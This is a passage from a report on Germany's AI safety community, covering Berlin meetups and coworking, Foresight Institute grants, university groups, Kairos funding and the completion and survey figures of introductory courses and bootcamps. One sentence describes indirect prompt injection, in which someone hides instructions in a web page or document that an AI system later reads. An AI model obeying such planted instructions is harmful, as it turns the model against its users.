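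The third venue is the Cambridge Innovation Center (CIC) on Lohmühlenstraße, where the network rents desks from Æthos, a non-profit hub for responsible AI startups. AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC* had a fuller programme, with optional introductions and pitches at 13:00, lunch at 13:15 and a talk or workshop at 14:00. At one of these events, Ben Balde of ControlAI described the organisation's campaign to prevent human extinction from AI, which had the support of more than 100 British lawmakers and was expanding to Germany. AI Safety Berlin was still advertising coworking at CIC in September 2026.

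The organisers welcome newcomers to all of these days, but the format best suits people who already have something to work on. A researcher on a grant or a remote contract gets company and can have lunch with people who understand the work. A student can bring coursework or a fellowship application and ask someone to read it over lunch. People with conventional office jobs can attend the evening meetups much more easily.

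### The Foresight Institute's node

The Æthos space shares a door with the Berlin "node" of the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies. A node combines an office with grants and computing power. The Foresight Institute announced two nodes in *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* to mark its 40th anniversary, and it planned to open both on 1 April 2026, according to the grants database Granted AI. Royes wrote in *Today is a big day for Foresight* that chance meetings between people from the two spaces, on the way to get coffee, were often the most interesting part of his week. He manages the Berlin node and so has an interest in promoting it, but the arrangement does put AI Safety Berlin's guests near people with paid projects.

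The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000, and the current round closes on 31 October 2026. Individuals, teams, charities and companies can apply for money, a desk, computing power or a combination, but companies have to explain why they need a grant. The computing power comes from private clusters, which suits projects that can't send sensitive data to a commercial provider. Foresight strongly prefers applicants who will regularly work at a node or spend dedicated time there.

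Its staff check proposals for fit and quality, then send the strong ones to technical advisers, and the whole review takes about three months. They look for projects that could reduce existential risk from AI and can reach concrete milestones within one to three years. They also favour speculative ideas and teams with a record in the field, and they want applicants to use AI for work they might otherwise have hired people to do. Grantees must publish their code, data and results as open source. Unsuccessful applicants get no individual feedback, which is a pity for newcomers, who would learn the most from it.

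The Foresight Institute's grant terms have changed quickly. Earlier in 2026 it reviewed applications every quarter, made grants as small as $10,000, and preferred open-source projects but did not require them. It awarded about $3 million a year, enough for at least 30 grants at the top of the range, though projects in San Francisco and Berlin shared this money. It gave larger amounts to AI safety than to longevity and nanotechnology. In the current round, the smaller grants go to human empowerment and to AI insurance and governance. The larger ones go to everything else, including nanotechnology and whole-brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain in software. Some of the better-funded work still concerns AI risk, such as computing hardware that individuals and communities control. But a governance project can now get less money than a scientific project that would count as AI safety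 only on a broad definition.

These grants could support a researcher in Berlin for months, and few other local organisations offer anything comparable. They are a poor first step for people who have only finished an introductory course, who seldom have a project to propose or a track record. The node's events may be more accessible to them. Royes planned monthly salons and a two-day workshop in July on AI security, privacy and decentralised cooperation, after which participants could stay and keep working together at the node.

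### What the guest counts show

AI Safety Berlin and its partners take registrations through the website Luma, which shows the number of guests for each event. Most listings don't give a year, so some dates below are approximate.

| Event | Date | Guests | Count | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk by Markov | Early 2025 | 43 | After | AI Safety Berlin |
| Governance meetup | By May 2025 | 11 | After | Allgaier and Hecker |
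| AI Futures Forum | Unknown | 76 | After | BlueDot Impact |
| Coworking, Techspace | Unknown | 15 | After | AI Safety Berlin |
| Coworking, Machwerk | By April 2026 | 22 | After | AI Safety Berlin |
| Coworking, Machwerk | Unknown | 9 | After | AI Safety Berlin |
| Coworking, CIC | 2026 | 22 | Before | AI Safety Berlin |
| Coworking and ControlAI talk, CIC | 2026 | 32 | Before | AI Safety Berlin |
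| Coworking, CIC | September 2026 | 4 | Before | AI Safety Berlin |
| *Europe 2031* evening | Summer 2026 | 206 | After | AI Safety Berlin |

Luma labels guests "Going" before an event and "Went" afterwards. The label seems to change automatically, so "43 Went" most likely means 43 people registered. Some people who register for a free event don't come, and others bring unregistered friends. No organiser appears to have published a headcount from the door.

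Guest counts from before an event are even weaker evidence, because people can sign up or cancel until the last moment. The September coworking day may have had four guests listed because the listing was new, so the count doesn't show that interest had collapsed since the ControlAI talk.

The totals also don't show how many different people take part. AI Safety Berlin listed 12 guests for a third day at Machwerk, which brings the total for the three days there to 43. That could be 43 people who each came once, or as few as 22, some of whom came two or three times. The difference matters to a field-builder because the first would mean that many people try a coworking day and don't return, while the second would mean a small group of regulars who probably know each other's work.

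### What regular meetings can do for a career

The clearest testimony comes from Lucie Philippon, who started an AI safety meetup in Berlin with a friend in 2022, possibly the one at Lei's Küche. tEAmwork gave them a place to meet, and she wrote under Schulze's appeal that it had been instrumental in "getting me to see myself as someone who can contribute to important causes". She was donating $50 to the office when she wrote this, and people it hadn't helped had little reason to comment. Her account is still plausible, because someone who has only read about AI safety may assume that the people in it are unusually brilliant, and spending an evening with a few of them tends to change that impression.

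People also make acquaintances at meetups who can make a big difference when they apply for positions, as a former classmate did for the grantmaker who applied to Coefficient Giving. Most people in Berlin have no such classmate, but someone who goes to a meetup every month for a year will probably know several people who have applied for a fellowship or interviewed applicants. Between events, members can ask each other questions in AI Safety Berlin's Telegram chat.

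A meetup can't replace supervised work, though. Twelve evenings with nearly two hours of discussion each add up to about 22 hours, just over half a working week, and much of that is small talk with people a newcomer will never work with. Nobody at a meetup has to read a newcomer's code or tell them that their research question is bad. Employers will also want evidence of what an applicant can do, which attendance doesn't provide.

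Berlin's small professional community also limits what anyone can learn about jobs. If the city had about ten full-time governance professionals in 2025, only a few could have been hiring at any time, and a newcomer might have met the whole group within a few months. Remote workers can pass on news from employers in other countries, but those vacancies are often open to applicants everywhere.

AI Safety Berlin presumably already has registration lists, which it could use to check how many newcomers come back within three months and whether people who start with a large event like the *Europe 2031* evening later come to a coworking day. The organisers would have to ask attendees whether they had changed jobs.

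## University groups and groups in other cities

Outside Berlin, most AI safety groups in Germany are at universities, and students run most of them. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *Communities* (2026), an international directory dated 30 March 2026, lists six groups in other German cities. It rates Aachen, Tübingen and Frankfurt "very active", Saarland "active", and Munich and Würzburg "inactive". The directory has no attendance figures, so these ratings don't show how large the groups are.

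Few groups have published a founding date, so the table gives the earliest trace of each one.

| Group | Earliest trace | Size | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Saarland | By October 2025 | 78 registered for one event | Event in June 2026 |
| AI Safety Aachen | By early 2026 | 47 members on Meetup | "Very active", March 2026 |
| AI Safety Tübingen | By early 2026 | Unknown | "Very active", March 2026 |
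| Frankfurt AI Safety | Early 2026 | Unknown | "Very active", March 2026 |
| University of Bonn reading group | February 2025 | Unknown | Session in May 2026 |
| EA Bonn's AI safety group | By January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hertie AI Policy Initiative, Berlin | By summer 2026 | Unknown | Event in summer 2026 |
| Munich AI Alignment (MAIA) | Unknown | Unknown | "Inactive", March 2026 |
| AI Safety Würzburg | Unknown | Unknown | "Inactive", March 2026 |

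Munich's entry is surprising because the city has one of the country's largest EA groups and two big universities. MAIA was meant to be a place for research and coworking as well as reading. If the rating is right, a large pool of students and an existing EA community were not enough to keep MAIA going.

The directory *Communities* doesn't seem to list any group in Heidelberg, Karlsruhe, Göttingen, Darmstadt or Hamburg, although Karlsruhe and Darmstadt have large technical universities. Small groups are easy to miss, though, and the directory doesn't seem to include either Bonn group. There is little record of a group at Ulm University beyond the announcement *live Q&A*. The group met in a campus café for a 25-minute introduction to AI safety, then watched an online talk by Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who was then a researcher at OpenAI.

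In February 2026 Safe AI Germany (SAIGE), the new national organisation, said it was helping people start groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Kassel. Its later post, *Safe AI Germany (SAIGE)*, lists Nuremberg instead of Kassel. It is unclear whether the Kassel or Nuremberg group has met yet.

### Saarland and its research incubator

AI Safety Saarland opened with a talk by Kirchner, who had since moved to Anthropic. People could attend at Saarland University's Innovation Center in Saarbrücken or on Zoom, and the organisers also presented a research programme, a fellowship and the semester's events. SAIGE says that Manon Kempermann, who founded AI Safety Saarland, organised a talk with Anthropic that had more than 300 attendees. This was presumably the same event, and if so, the figure probably includes people on Zoom.

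The group is best known for its Interdisciplinary Research Incubator, in which participants work on research projects with mentors. SAIGE modelled its own national incubator on it and recruited Kempermann to lead the technical side. Her job there includes finding mentors and pairing them with participants, so she presumably did something similar in Saarbrücken. The Saarbrücken incubator's name suggests that it also admitted people from outside computer science.

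AI Safety Saarland doesn't seem to have published the incubator's admission criteria, its method of matching students with mentors or a list of finished projects, so outsiders have little else to judge it by. SAIGE calls the model successful but gives no numbers. Kempermann has presented her paper *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* at a 2026 conference in Paris, but nothing connects it to the incubator, and she also works as a research assistant at an institute for societal computing.

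A student group in Saarbrücken has unusually good access to researchers. The city has CISPA, a national centre for information security; a branch of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence; and a Max Planck institute for software systems, where Kempermann was writing her thesis. For its *Semester Kickoff* in April 2026, AI Safety Saarland booked a CISPA faculty member, a doctoral researcher from DFKI and Christoph Endres, a co-discoverer of indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will later read.

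Endres returned for AI Safety Saarland's *AI Security Afternoon* in June, along with three speakers from CISPA. Two of their talks were about security threats to AI systems, and the third was about when simple machine learning models do better than complicated ones. These are useful people to meet for a student who wants to work on AI security, but the June talks had less for someone interested in whether future systems will pursue their developers' goals.

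### Aachen and its EA group

AI Safety Aachen is a student-led group at RWTH Aachen, one of Germany's largest technical universities. It runs programmes, hackathons and discussions, and members help each other make long-term plans to contribute through a career, volunteering or advocacy. Anyone can attend for free. The group has 47 members on the events website Meetup, but that number is a poor guide to its size because joining takes one click and regulars may not sign up.

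The group developed alongside EA Aachen, one of the three largest EA groups in Germany. The new group's founder, a computer scientist, has also helped organise EA Aachen, so it probably had experienced help and some interested people from the start, unlike the failed student group in Berlin.

According to SAIGE, the founder, who advises it, has received a community-builder grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and a Pathfinder Support Grant from Kairos, a non-profit that funds and advises student AI safety groups. SAIGE doesn't give the amounts or say whether the Open Philanthropy grant was for the EA group, the AI safety group or both.

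Running separate AI safety and EA groups lets the same few people in Aachen apply to two funders. Kairos funds AI safety groups but refers EA groups to CEA (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*), so they can apply to Kairos for an evening on AI and to CEA for an evening on global poverty.

RWTH Aachen also teaches the subject in its *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2025/2026*, which had 20 places for master's and advanced bachelor's students. They worked in pairs on recent papers. The topics included robustness, explainability, bias and privacy, so the seminar covered more than severe harm from advanced AI. Still, a lecturer who has seen a student work through a hard paper may be willing to supervise a thesis on a related question.

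### Tübingen, Bonn, Frankfurt and the Hertie School

AI Safety Tübingen, a student-run group, organises talks and a reading group. It has specialists nearby, and in summer 2026 three of these specialists taught *AI Safety* at the University of Tübingen, a lecture course with exercises for master's students. The course concentrated on language models and AI agents and was worth six credit points. When students can learn the basics for credit, a student group has less need to teach them and can spend more time on new research and careers.

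Bonn's older reading group belongs to a research team, so students who attend can meet a possible supervisor. Florian Mai started the mAI alignment lab at the University of Bonn in January 2025 and its reading group the following month. The group was still active in May 2026, when the Lamarr Institute advertised an hour-long discussion of an Anthropic paper, in person or on Zoom (*AI Safety Reading Group*, 2026). Mai's team has also offered a seminar on the ethics of artificial general intelligence and, from October 2025, a course called the AI alignment lab. The team researches defences against emergent misalignment, the effect that AI Safety Berlin discussed at its March 2025 meetup.

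EA Bonn has started a reading group for AI safety papers and posts, which plans to meet every two weeks. It first met in the university's law building, where attendees were to settle the details. This may be the Bonn group that SAIGE is supporting, though neither organisation says so.

Frankfurt's group serves the city rather than a university. It held its first meeting in a café near the Ostbahnhof, under the title *AI Safety Meetup (for professionals, researchers, students and curious minds)*. The organisers promised a relaxed discussion instead of a lecture, and the agenda included choosing topics for later sessions. The group now meets every two weeks. SAIGE thinks Frankfurt is a good location for people changing careers, which makes sense given its many banks and consultancies.

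Students run the Hertie AI Policy Initiative at the Hertie School, a graduate school of public policy in Berlin. They debate and research AI governance and meet experts who might know of jobs. The initiative has a different membership from the city's meetups. It hosted the *Europe 2031* evening with AI Safety Berlin, which also advertised the event to its network, so the large turnout is weak evidence of the initiative's own size. Groups based at technical universities have few policy students, and the initiative gives these students an obvious place to start.

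### One semester

A student group has to fit its programme into a short teaching period. In Tübingen, the summer semester of 2026 ran from 13 April to 20 July. A reading group that meets every two weeks has about seven sessions in that time, and public holidays can reduce this to six.

University groups recruit first, while students still have free evenings. AI Safety Saarland held its kick-off on 16 April, from late afternoon until 20:00, and 78 people registered. After the talks, the speakers discussed questions such as whether human oversight of AI is real protection or "just safety theater", and everyone could then stay for drinks. An organiser's main task at such an event is to get people to commit to something smaller and more regular, because most of them could easily forget about it afterwards.

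The next stage is a reading group or an introductory course such as AI Safety Collab. A reading group takes less work to prepare, and people can miss a week. A course builds knowledge step by step, but someone who misses two sessions may find it hard to return. An eight-week course that starts at the end of April finishes in late June. Exams begin about a month later, which leaves very little time for a project.

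Student participation tends to drop first at exam time. Many German courses base the whole grade on one final exam, so voluntary work is the obvious thing to give up in July and again in February. A project can continue into the semester break, but by then some participants have internships or have gone home. SAIGE scheduled its incubator around German semester dates because programmes elsewhere seldom fit them.

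Groups also need supervisors for research projects. Students can run a good discussion of a paper without an expert, but a beginner doing research needs someone who can spot a bad question before the student has spent two months on it. Saarbrücken, Tübingen and Bonn have people who could do this. Groups elsewhere can direct members to a remote programme such as SPAR, but those members must compete with applicants from around the world.

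The third is the handover. A typical master's degree takes four semesters. Someone who joins a group in the first semester might help run it in the second and third, then spend the fourth on a thesis, so the group needs a new organiser roughly every year. Departing organisers know which lecturers answer emails and how to get a room, but often nobody has written this down. SAIGE describes its purpose partly as moving beyond "volatile student initiatives". It has an interest in this diagnosis because it is asking donors to fund a stable national organisation, and it gives no count of groups that have closed. The groups in Munich and Würzburg would fit the pattern, but their organisers don't seem to have explained what happened.

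AI Safety Saarland hasn't clearly passed this test yet either. It held events in April and June 2026, after Kempermann had taken on her work for SAIGE, which suggests that other people do some of the organising. But early that year, SAIGE still described her as the director of its incubator. It will be easier to judge whether the group can last once she and the other early organisers have left the university.

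Some groups are less vulnerable to student turnover. Mai is not a student, so the Bonn reading group can continue when a whole year of students leaves, at least while he has his position. The professionals in Frankfurt may move away or lose interest, but they don't all leave after four semesters.

### Money and mentoring from Kairos

Kairos began in mid-2024 and is now the main funder of student AI safety groups worldwide. It first offered organisers at least three weeks of mentoring, reaching more than 35 universities. Open Philanthropy funded some of this work with an $886,285 grant. In July 2025, Open Philanthropy handed its funding of most university AI safety groups over to Kairos, which combined the funding with its mentoring in the Pathfinder Fellowship.

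Pathfinder is for students in any country who organise groups on technical AI safety or AI policy. The application takes about an hour and includes written answers and two recorded ones. Kairos pairs each successful applicant with an experienced organiser for a semester. These mentors help with planning and specific problems, such as what to do when half of a reading group stops coming. Kempermann is one of the mentors, so people in Germany give advice through the programme as well as receive it.

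Each group initially gets $500, and its organisers then work out a fuller budget with their mentor. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* lists computing power, speaker events and pizza as examples of what the money can buy. Graduate students can also apply for a stipend for their own time. When Covarrubias and Topaz announced the programme, they hadn't decided how to pay these stipends. This matters in Germany because a payment can affect a student's tax and health insurance.

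Experienced organisers can apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant, which provides money without mentoring. They submit a budget for a semester or a year, and Kairos promises a decision within a month. New organisers normally have to complete Pathfinder first, although Kairos can fund a group quickly in exceptional circumstances. The Aachen founder's grant therefore suggests some earlier contact with Kairos's programmes.

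Pathfinder's calendar suits American universities better than German ones. The deadline in Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* was 28 July, eight days after teaching ended in Tübingen and in the middle of many students' exams. Winter semester teaching in Germany doesn't start until October, so a group that chooses its new organisers at its first meeting of the semester would miss the deadline.

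Pathfinder also leaves out groups that aren't affiliated with a university, which may include Frankfurt AI Safety. EA city groups have a similar problem with CEA's mentoring. Nico Hillbrand, a community builder in Aachen, welcomed SAIGE because he wanted more support for local groups than Kairos and the EA network already offer.

Kairos is unlikely to run short of money soon. Around mid-2026 it announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for the next two years, which will also fund its other programmes, including SPAR, and new organisations. It had only three employees in January 2026, so it will have to hire quickly to spend the money well. For a German group, the harder problem is probably finding a student with time to apply for a grant and run the programme.

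### From a reading group to a career

Jonathan Mannhart, who organises a local group, wrote under SAIGE's funding appeal that running a group is worthwhile but often leaves out what matters most. Members discuss the readings but still need introductions to people who can help them change career. He added that university groups don't appeal to everyone. He was recommending that people fund SAIGE, which promises to fill this gap.

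A few documented careers seem to contradict him. The director of EA Switzerland, a mechanical engineer by training, was previously a key organiser of EA Aachen. The founder of AI Safety Aachen went on to help organise the EU AI Safety Forum and to advise SAIGE. Kempermann moved from a student group to a leading role in a national organisation within a few years, while continuing her research.

All three ran their groups, though, and most of the work they moved into was field-building. An organiser has to write to researchers, apply for money and meet organisers from other cities. Early in 2026, for example, the Aachen and Saarland groups spent a weekend with SAIGE's director, Jessica Pu Wang, discussing what local groups needed. Someone who only attends seven reading sessions gets none of this practice and far fewer introductions. No German group seems to have published an example of an ordinary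 member going from its reading group to a research or policy job, so the known careers are compatible with Mannhart's view.

They may also overstate how much organising helped these three. People who start an AI safety group are already unusually committed, and some would have entered the field without one. Even so, a student who has been to a few sessions and wants to go further would probably learn more by inviting the next speaker than by reading another paper.

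## Introductory courses and what they achieve

People who live far from an active group, or who want more structure than a reading group offers, can take an introductory course. Most run online, so a beginner in Würzburg can take them as easily as one in Berlin. AI Safety Collab has the closest connection to Germany, and its organisers have published attendance and survey figures for two German cohorts.

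### How AI Safety Collab works

Applicants to the German course chose between an alignment track and a governance track. For eight weeks, participants read set texts on their own and then discussed them in a small group with a moderator, usually online. They could also do a project. Since participants learn mainly from the readings, moderators don't have to be researchers, which makes it fairly easy to add groups.

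The organisers' report, AIS Collab Germany, lists a time commitment of two to three hours a week. Participants reported preparing for about 135 minutes a week in winter 2023 and 145 in summer 2024, so the discussion was probably in addition to the advertised time.

### The two German cohorts

The counts below come from the organisers' attendance logs, and the completion rates follow from them.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
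|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least once | 63 | 60 |
| Finished | 30 | 38 |
| Finished, as share of applicants | 25% | 46% |
| Finished, as share of those who attended | 48% | 63% |
| Attendance at the start | About 90% | About 78% |
| Attendance later on | About 40% by week 8 | About 38% in weeks 6–7, 48% at the end |
| Projects submitted | Fewer than 5 | 2 |
| Moderators | 16 | 9 |
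| Groups | About 10 online, 2–4 in person | 8 online, 1 in person |

In winter 2023 the course lost more people before the first session than during the following eight weeks. The organisers accepted almost everyone, and 55 of the 118 applicants never came. An application form takes a few minutes and the course was weeks away, so many people probably applied before considering whether they had time. In summer 2024 only 22 of the 82 people accepted never came.

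Better turnout explains a little under half of the rise in completion per applicant. If the 60 people who came in summer had finished at the winter rate, there would have been about 29 finishers, or 34 per cent of applicants. The rest of the rise, from 34 to 46 per cent, came from more of those who came staying to the end. Stricter selection can't be the reason, since the organisers turned away only one applicant in summer. They don't say what they changed. The mix of finishers also changed, from 15 in each track in winter to 32 in alignment and six in governance in summer.

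The organisers put "successful" in quotation marks when they count completions, and they don't define it. It can't have required a project. It can't have required attending the last session either, because 38 people finished the summer course but only about 29 (48 per cent) were attending at the end.

Far fewer people would have finished under a stricter definition. The French AI safety centre CeSIA publishes the *AI Safety Atlas*, a free textbook that AI Safety Collab later adopted. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists the usual requirements for a certificate from a course that uses the Atlas, which are attendance at 80 per cent of sessions (seven in an eight-week course), active participation, and a final project or an equivalent contribution. If the German course had required a project, at most four people would have finished in winter and two in summer. The German organisers broke no rules,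 since CeSIA lets each course set its own, but they evidently counted people as finished if they had attended a fair number of discussions.

They recognized the problem and recommended compulsory exercises, a final quiz, obligatory projects with a small prize, and harder requirements for certificates. These changes would probably lower the completion rate but make it more informative. Some dropouts are also good outcomes, since a person who learns in three weeks that AI safety is not for them has saved a lot of time.

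### Did the course change anyone's plans?

The organisers report that about a quarter of participants in each cohort were interested in an AI safety career, and that about 50 per cent in winter and 25 per cent in summer would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. These figures come from surveys that about 18 of 63 participants answered in winter and about eight of 60 in summer. They would be impressive for a cheap online course if they were right.

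The apparent fall from 50 per cent in winter to 25 per cent in summer may be chance, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two figures overlap widely. The summer figure is two people out of eight, so one more or one fewer would have moved it by 12.5 percentage points. Even if the eight had been a random sample of a large group, the interval would run from about 3 to 65 per cent. The winter figure is about nine people out of 18, with an interval from 26 to 74 per cent.

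The eight respondents were not a random sample. The organisers sent the main survey at the end of the course, when about half of the participants had stopped coming, so the replies are probably more positive than those of the whole group would have been. In the worst case, everyone with career plans replied, and the true share in summer was two out of 60, or 3 per cent. The share could also be higher than the quarter found among respondents, because people who had just started applying for fellowships may have been too busy to reply. The organisers fairly call their results "indicative rather than definitive", but they also describe the response rate of 13 per cent as moderate, when it is low.

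According to the report's summary, about a quarter of participants planned a long-term career in AI safety, but the detailed results support a weaker claim. The winter figure includes internships and theses, and the summer figure covers people who planned to "explore" careers related to AI safety. Planning to explore a career is a much smaller commitment than accepting a job, and enthusiasm tends to be highest in the week a course ends. The organisers recommended a follow-up survey after three months, but they don't seem to have published one.

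Respondents could only guess what they would have done without the course. BlueDot Impact was already teaching similar material online, so some of the people who credited the German course might have found BlueDot a few months later. The two survey results also can't be combined, because the organisers don't say whether the two summer respondents who were interested in a career were the same two who said they would not otherwise have engaged. If they were different people, both of those interested in a career would have found the field anyway.

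BlueDot Impact avoided some of these difficulties when it assessed its own 2022 alignment course. According to its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, staff used application forms to estimate that 18 of the 342 people offered a place (5 per cent) already worked on AI safety. They later checked every participant's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. This method includes people who would never answer a survey, and the initial estimate keeps those 18 from being counted as successes. The method still can't show what the others would have done without the course, and it requires a judgement about what counts as a sign. But AI Safety Collab could do the same in a few days for its 68 German finishers, who all completed the course at least two years ago.

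The same few respondents gave their moderators and sessions at least 4 out of 5 in both cohorts. They rated the sense of community at about 9 out of 10, which is surprisingly high for a course held mostly on video calls. Their willingness to recommend the course to a peer fell from 7.8 to 7 out of 10.

### Nine or ten hours per finisher

The organisers estimate that running the course took nine to ten hours of work for each person who finished. That implies 270 to 300 hours for the winter cohort and 342 to 380 for the summer one, the latter equal to about nine weeks of full-time work for one person. The estimate probably covers both moderators and organisers, since their hours are charted together. It excludes the participants' own time, which came to 18 or 19 hours of preparation for anyone who did all the reading.

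They say that other introductory programmes take a similar effort, but don't name any. The number is useful mainly for planning, since an organiser who expects 20 finishers would need to find about 200 hours of help. How much the course achieved per hour of work depends on the weak survey results. If a quarter of finishers really went on to careers in the field, each career took 36 to 40 hours of work, about one working week, and hardly any other programme could match that. If only one finisher in 38 did, that one career took all the work put into the course.

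### From a German course to a worldwide one

In spring 2025, AI Safety Collab received 372 applications from around the world, mostly through existing local groups and with very little advertising. It accepted 312 people and assigned 236 to discussion groups. There were about four and a half times as many applications as in summer 2024 and about four times as many participants, though the organisers describe the growth as roughly fivefold.

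They also report a better ratio of participants to accepted applicants, 76 per cent compared with 73. The two percentages measure different things, because the 2024 figure counts people who came to at least one session, while the 2025 figure counts the 236 people assigned to a group, some of whom may never have attended. CeSIA also says that the course served more than 300 students in the second quarter of 2025, but this is close to the number accepted, so it too may include people who never attended.

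Berlin had 12 of the 234 participants whose location the organisers recorded, or 5 per cent. Only London, with 32, and Paris, with 15, had more. But 12 is small compared with the 60 participants in the course's last German cohort, in 2024. For Germany to match that total, at least 48 of the about 112 people who lived in places the organisers don't list would have had to live there, which seems unlikely.

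The change to a larger course can give participants in Germany more meeting times to choose from, and a group can borrow moderators from elsewhere if its own city has none. Organisers no longer have to build a website and write an application form for a few dozen people. The main loss is local contact. Someone in Aachen who spends eight weeks talking to people in Toronto and Oslo may finish the course without knowing anyone nearby who could tell them about the next meetup. The German organisers had also planned readings on German and EU governance, but it is unclear whether these ever appeared.

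AI Safety Collab, a programme of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), tries to solve the contact problem through local groups. According to ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer Local Organizer Sign Ups Open*, groups could advertise the course in their own city, supply moderators if they had any, and talk one-to-one with engaged participants afterwards. The summer 2025 cohort ran from August to October, with eight weeks of discussion and an optional four-week project. The technical track used the Atlas and the governance track used BlueDot's readings.

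For its next cohort, *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, announced in December 2025, ENAIS replaced the eight-week course with an orientation week and four weeks of discussion. Groups had five to ten members. Local organisers could expect to work two to ten hours a week while recruiting and no more than three once the course began. ENAIS told a reader who asked that it didn't have the money to pay moderators. The shorter format suits the German groups, in which many people had stopped attending by the sixth week, but it allows only half as many discussions.

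Final results for the 2025 cohorts don't seem to be public. The German report still has blanks for attendance, completion and projects in spring 2025. ENAIS advertised a completion rate of 63 per cent in mid-2025 and 54 per cent that December, without saying which cohorts it counted or whether the rate was a share of applicants, people accepted or people who attended. The 63 per cent matches the German rate for summer 2024 among those who attended. If the 54 per cent applied to the 236 people in spring 2025, about 127 of them finished, more than three times as many as in summer 2024. The expansion would then have justified a lower completion rate. ENAIS also cites new local groups and "strong early-career transitions", but gives no numbers for either.

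AI Safety Collab's website now advertises the Better Futures Fellowship, a nine-week online programme about how to make the long-term future go well if humanity survives. It consists of five weeks of discussion and a four-week project that every participant must publish. The website lists 2,361 applicants, more than 1,000 participants and 173 moderators across 11 earlier rounds of AI safety courses, but does not give the number of participants who finished.

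AI Safety Collab's current round runs from 31 August to 1 November 2026. ENAIS (2026) states in *Applications Open* that the round is "not an introductory AI-safety course" and that applicants should already have relevant background. AI Safety Collab therefore seems to offer beginners nothing this autumn, and it hasn't said whether the introductory course will return. People in Germany can turn to the two-week introduction run by the national organisation SAIGE, or to BlueDot.

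### BlueDot Impact's online courses

BlueDot's courses have much the same format and are free. According to Longterm Wiki's machine-written summary of BlueDot's website, each course takes 25 to 30 hours and a new round starts every month. BlueDot asks applicants when they are available and tries to match them with a suitable group. It accepted 76 per cent of applicants to its 2022 alignment course and spent about £440 on each student.

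BlueDot ran an alignment course from June to October 2024, at about the same time as the second German cohort. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67 per cent of participants attended the eighth session, compared with about 48 per cent at the end of the German course. Half of BlueDot's participants completed a project, up from 36 per cent in the previous round, while in Germany two of 60 participants (3 per cent) submitted one. BlueDot rated 56 per cent of its submitted projects as high quality, though it graded them itself. It may also define a participant differently, but no plausible definition would close the gap in project completion.

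A finished project gives a newcomer something to show a fellowship or an employer. The comparison with BlueDot suggests that the low German number had more to do with the course than with beginners in general. BlueDot had paid staff, and the German organisers treated the project as an extra.

BlueDot also does more for its participants afterwards. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes staff looking for promising people during the course, introducing them to hiring managers and the heads of fellowships, and giving small grants to those ready to start a project. The organisers of a volunteer-led course can seldom provide this help. BlueDot's career results are also harder to interpret because staff choose whom to introduce. Its best-known recent figure, that a quarter of graduates find impactful roles within six months, has the problems of definition and missing totals that Thomas-Walters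 found.

### ML4Good's bootcamps

ML4Good offers a much more intensive course, in which about 20 people live and study together for just over a week. It began in France in 2022 as a project of the student organisation EffiSciences and has run at least two camps in Germany. CeSIA lists an early camp with participants from six countries and a later one that used the Atlas.

ML4Good advertised its 2024 German camp as ten days of technical training for people with some coding experience. Participants programmed in pairs with help from mentors, discussed research papers, heard talks from experts and got career advice. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, a participant's blog post, lists 25 participants, five teaching assistants, three organisers and a cook, in a giant house "in the middle of nowhere Germany". The participants ranged from students to founders of several companies, and most came from other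 European countries.

People who live together at a ten-day camp are much more likely to get to know each other than people who meet for an hour a week. Camps also prevent the gradual drop in attendance that online courses suffer. But they exclude people who can't take more than a week off, and they cost much more. An average camp costs about €30,000, or about €1,500 per participant, which is roughly three times what BlueDot spent per student in 2022. Staff are the largest expense, followed by the venue. Participants pay only for travel, and those who can't afford it can apply for help.

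ML4Good typically gets 130 to 150 applications per camp, interviews about 40 people for 15 minutes each and accepts about 20, or one in seven. It added the interviews because applicants had started using language models to write their forms, which made it harder to judge their motivation. It gives motivation and plans more weight than technical background. This is a sensible way to fill an expensive camp, but it selects the people who would be most likely to enter the field without ML4Good.

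ML4Good interviews and rejects about 20 people for each camp. They would suit the comparison that Thomas-Walters proposed, but ML4Good doesn't seem to have published one. ML4Good (2026) lists some employers and programmes that alumni have joined, including the UK's AI Security Institute, the European Commission, CeSIA and MATS, but doesn't give the number of people who went to each. ML4Good trains about 250 people a year by CeSIA's count, so a list of six good destinations could cover a large share of its alumni or very few.

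ML4Good has since shortened its camps to eight days and added a second track for people interested in policy, strategy or running organisations. In spring 2026 it planned a technical camp in "Central Europe", without naming a country, and its four camps for September and October were in Britain and France. People living in Germany can apply to any European camp, and they would probably meet much the same mix of people at a camp in France as at one in Germany.

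Most people now take an introductory course before a bootcamp. ML4Good looks for applicants who have taken a first step, such as finishing a BlueDot or university course, going to a local group's events or reading a lot on their own. It also wants people close to applying for a fellowship or a job. A German student could reasonably take BlueDot's course in the winter semester and apply for a spring camp, but ML4Good rejects about six in seven applicants, so a backup plan for the spring would be sensible.

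## Safe AI Germany, the attempt at a national organisation

German organisers had talked about a national AI safety organisation for years before anyone started one. Evander Hammer, who had worked on ML4Good bootcamps and AI Safety Collab, recalled these discussions on the fundraising page for Safe AI Germany (SAIGE). In December 2025, Jessica Pu Wang decided to try, and SAIGE started the following month.

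Wang is a mathematician. At the research organisation Epoch AI, she had recruited people for the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems for testing AI systems. She had also helped with ML4Good and AI Safety Collab, according to Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang*, a profile of her as a 2026 fellow.

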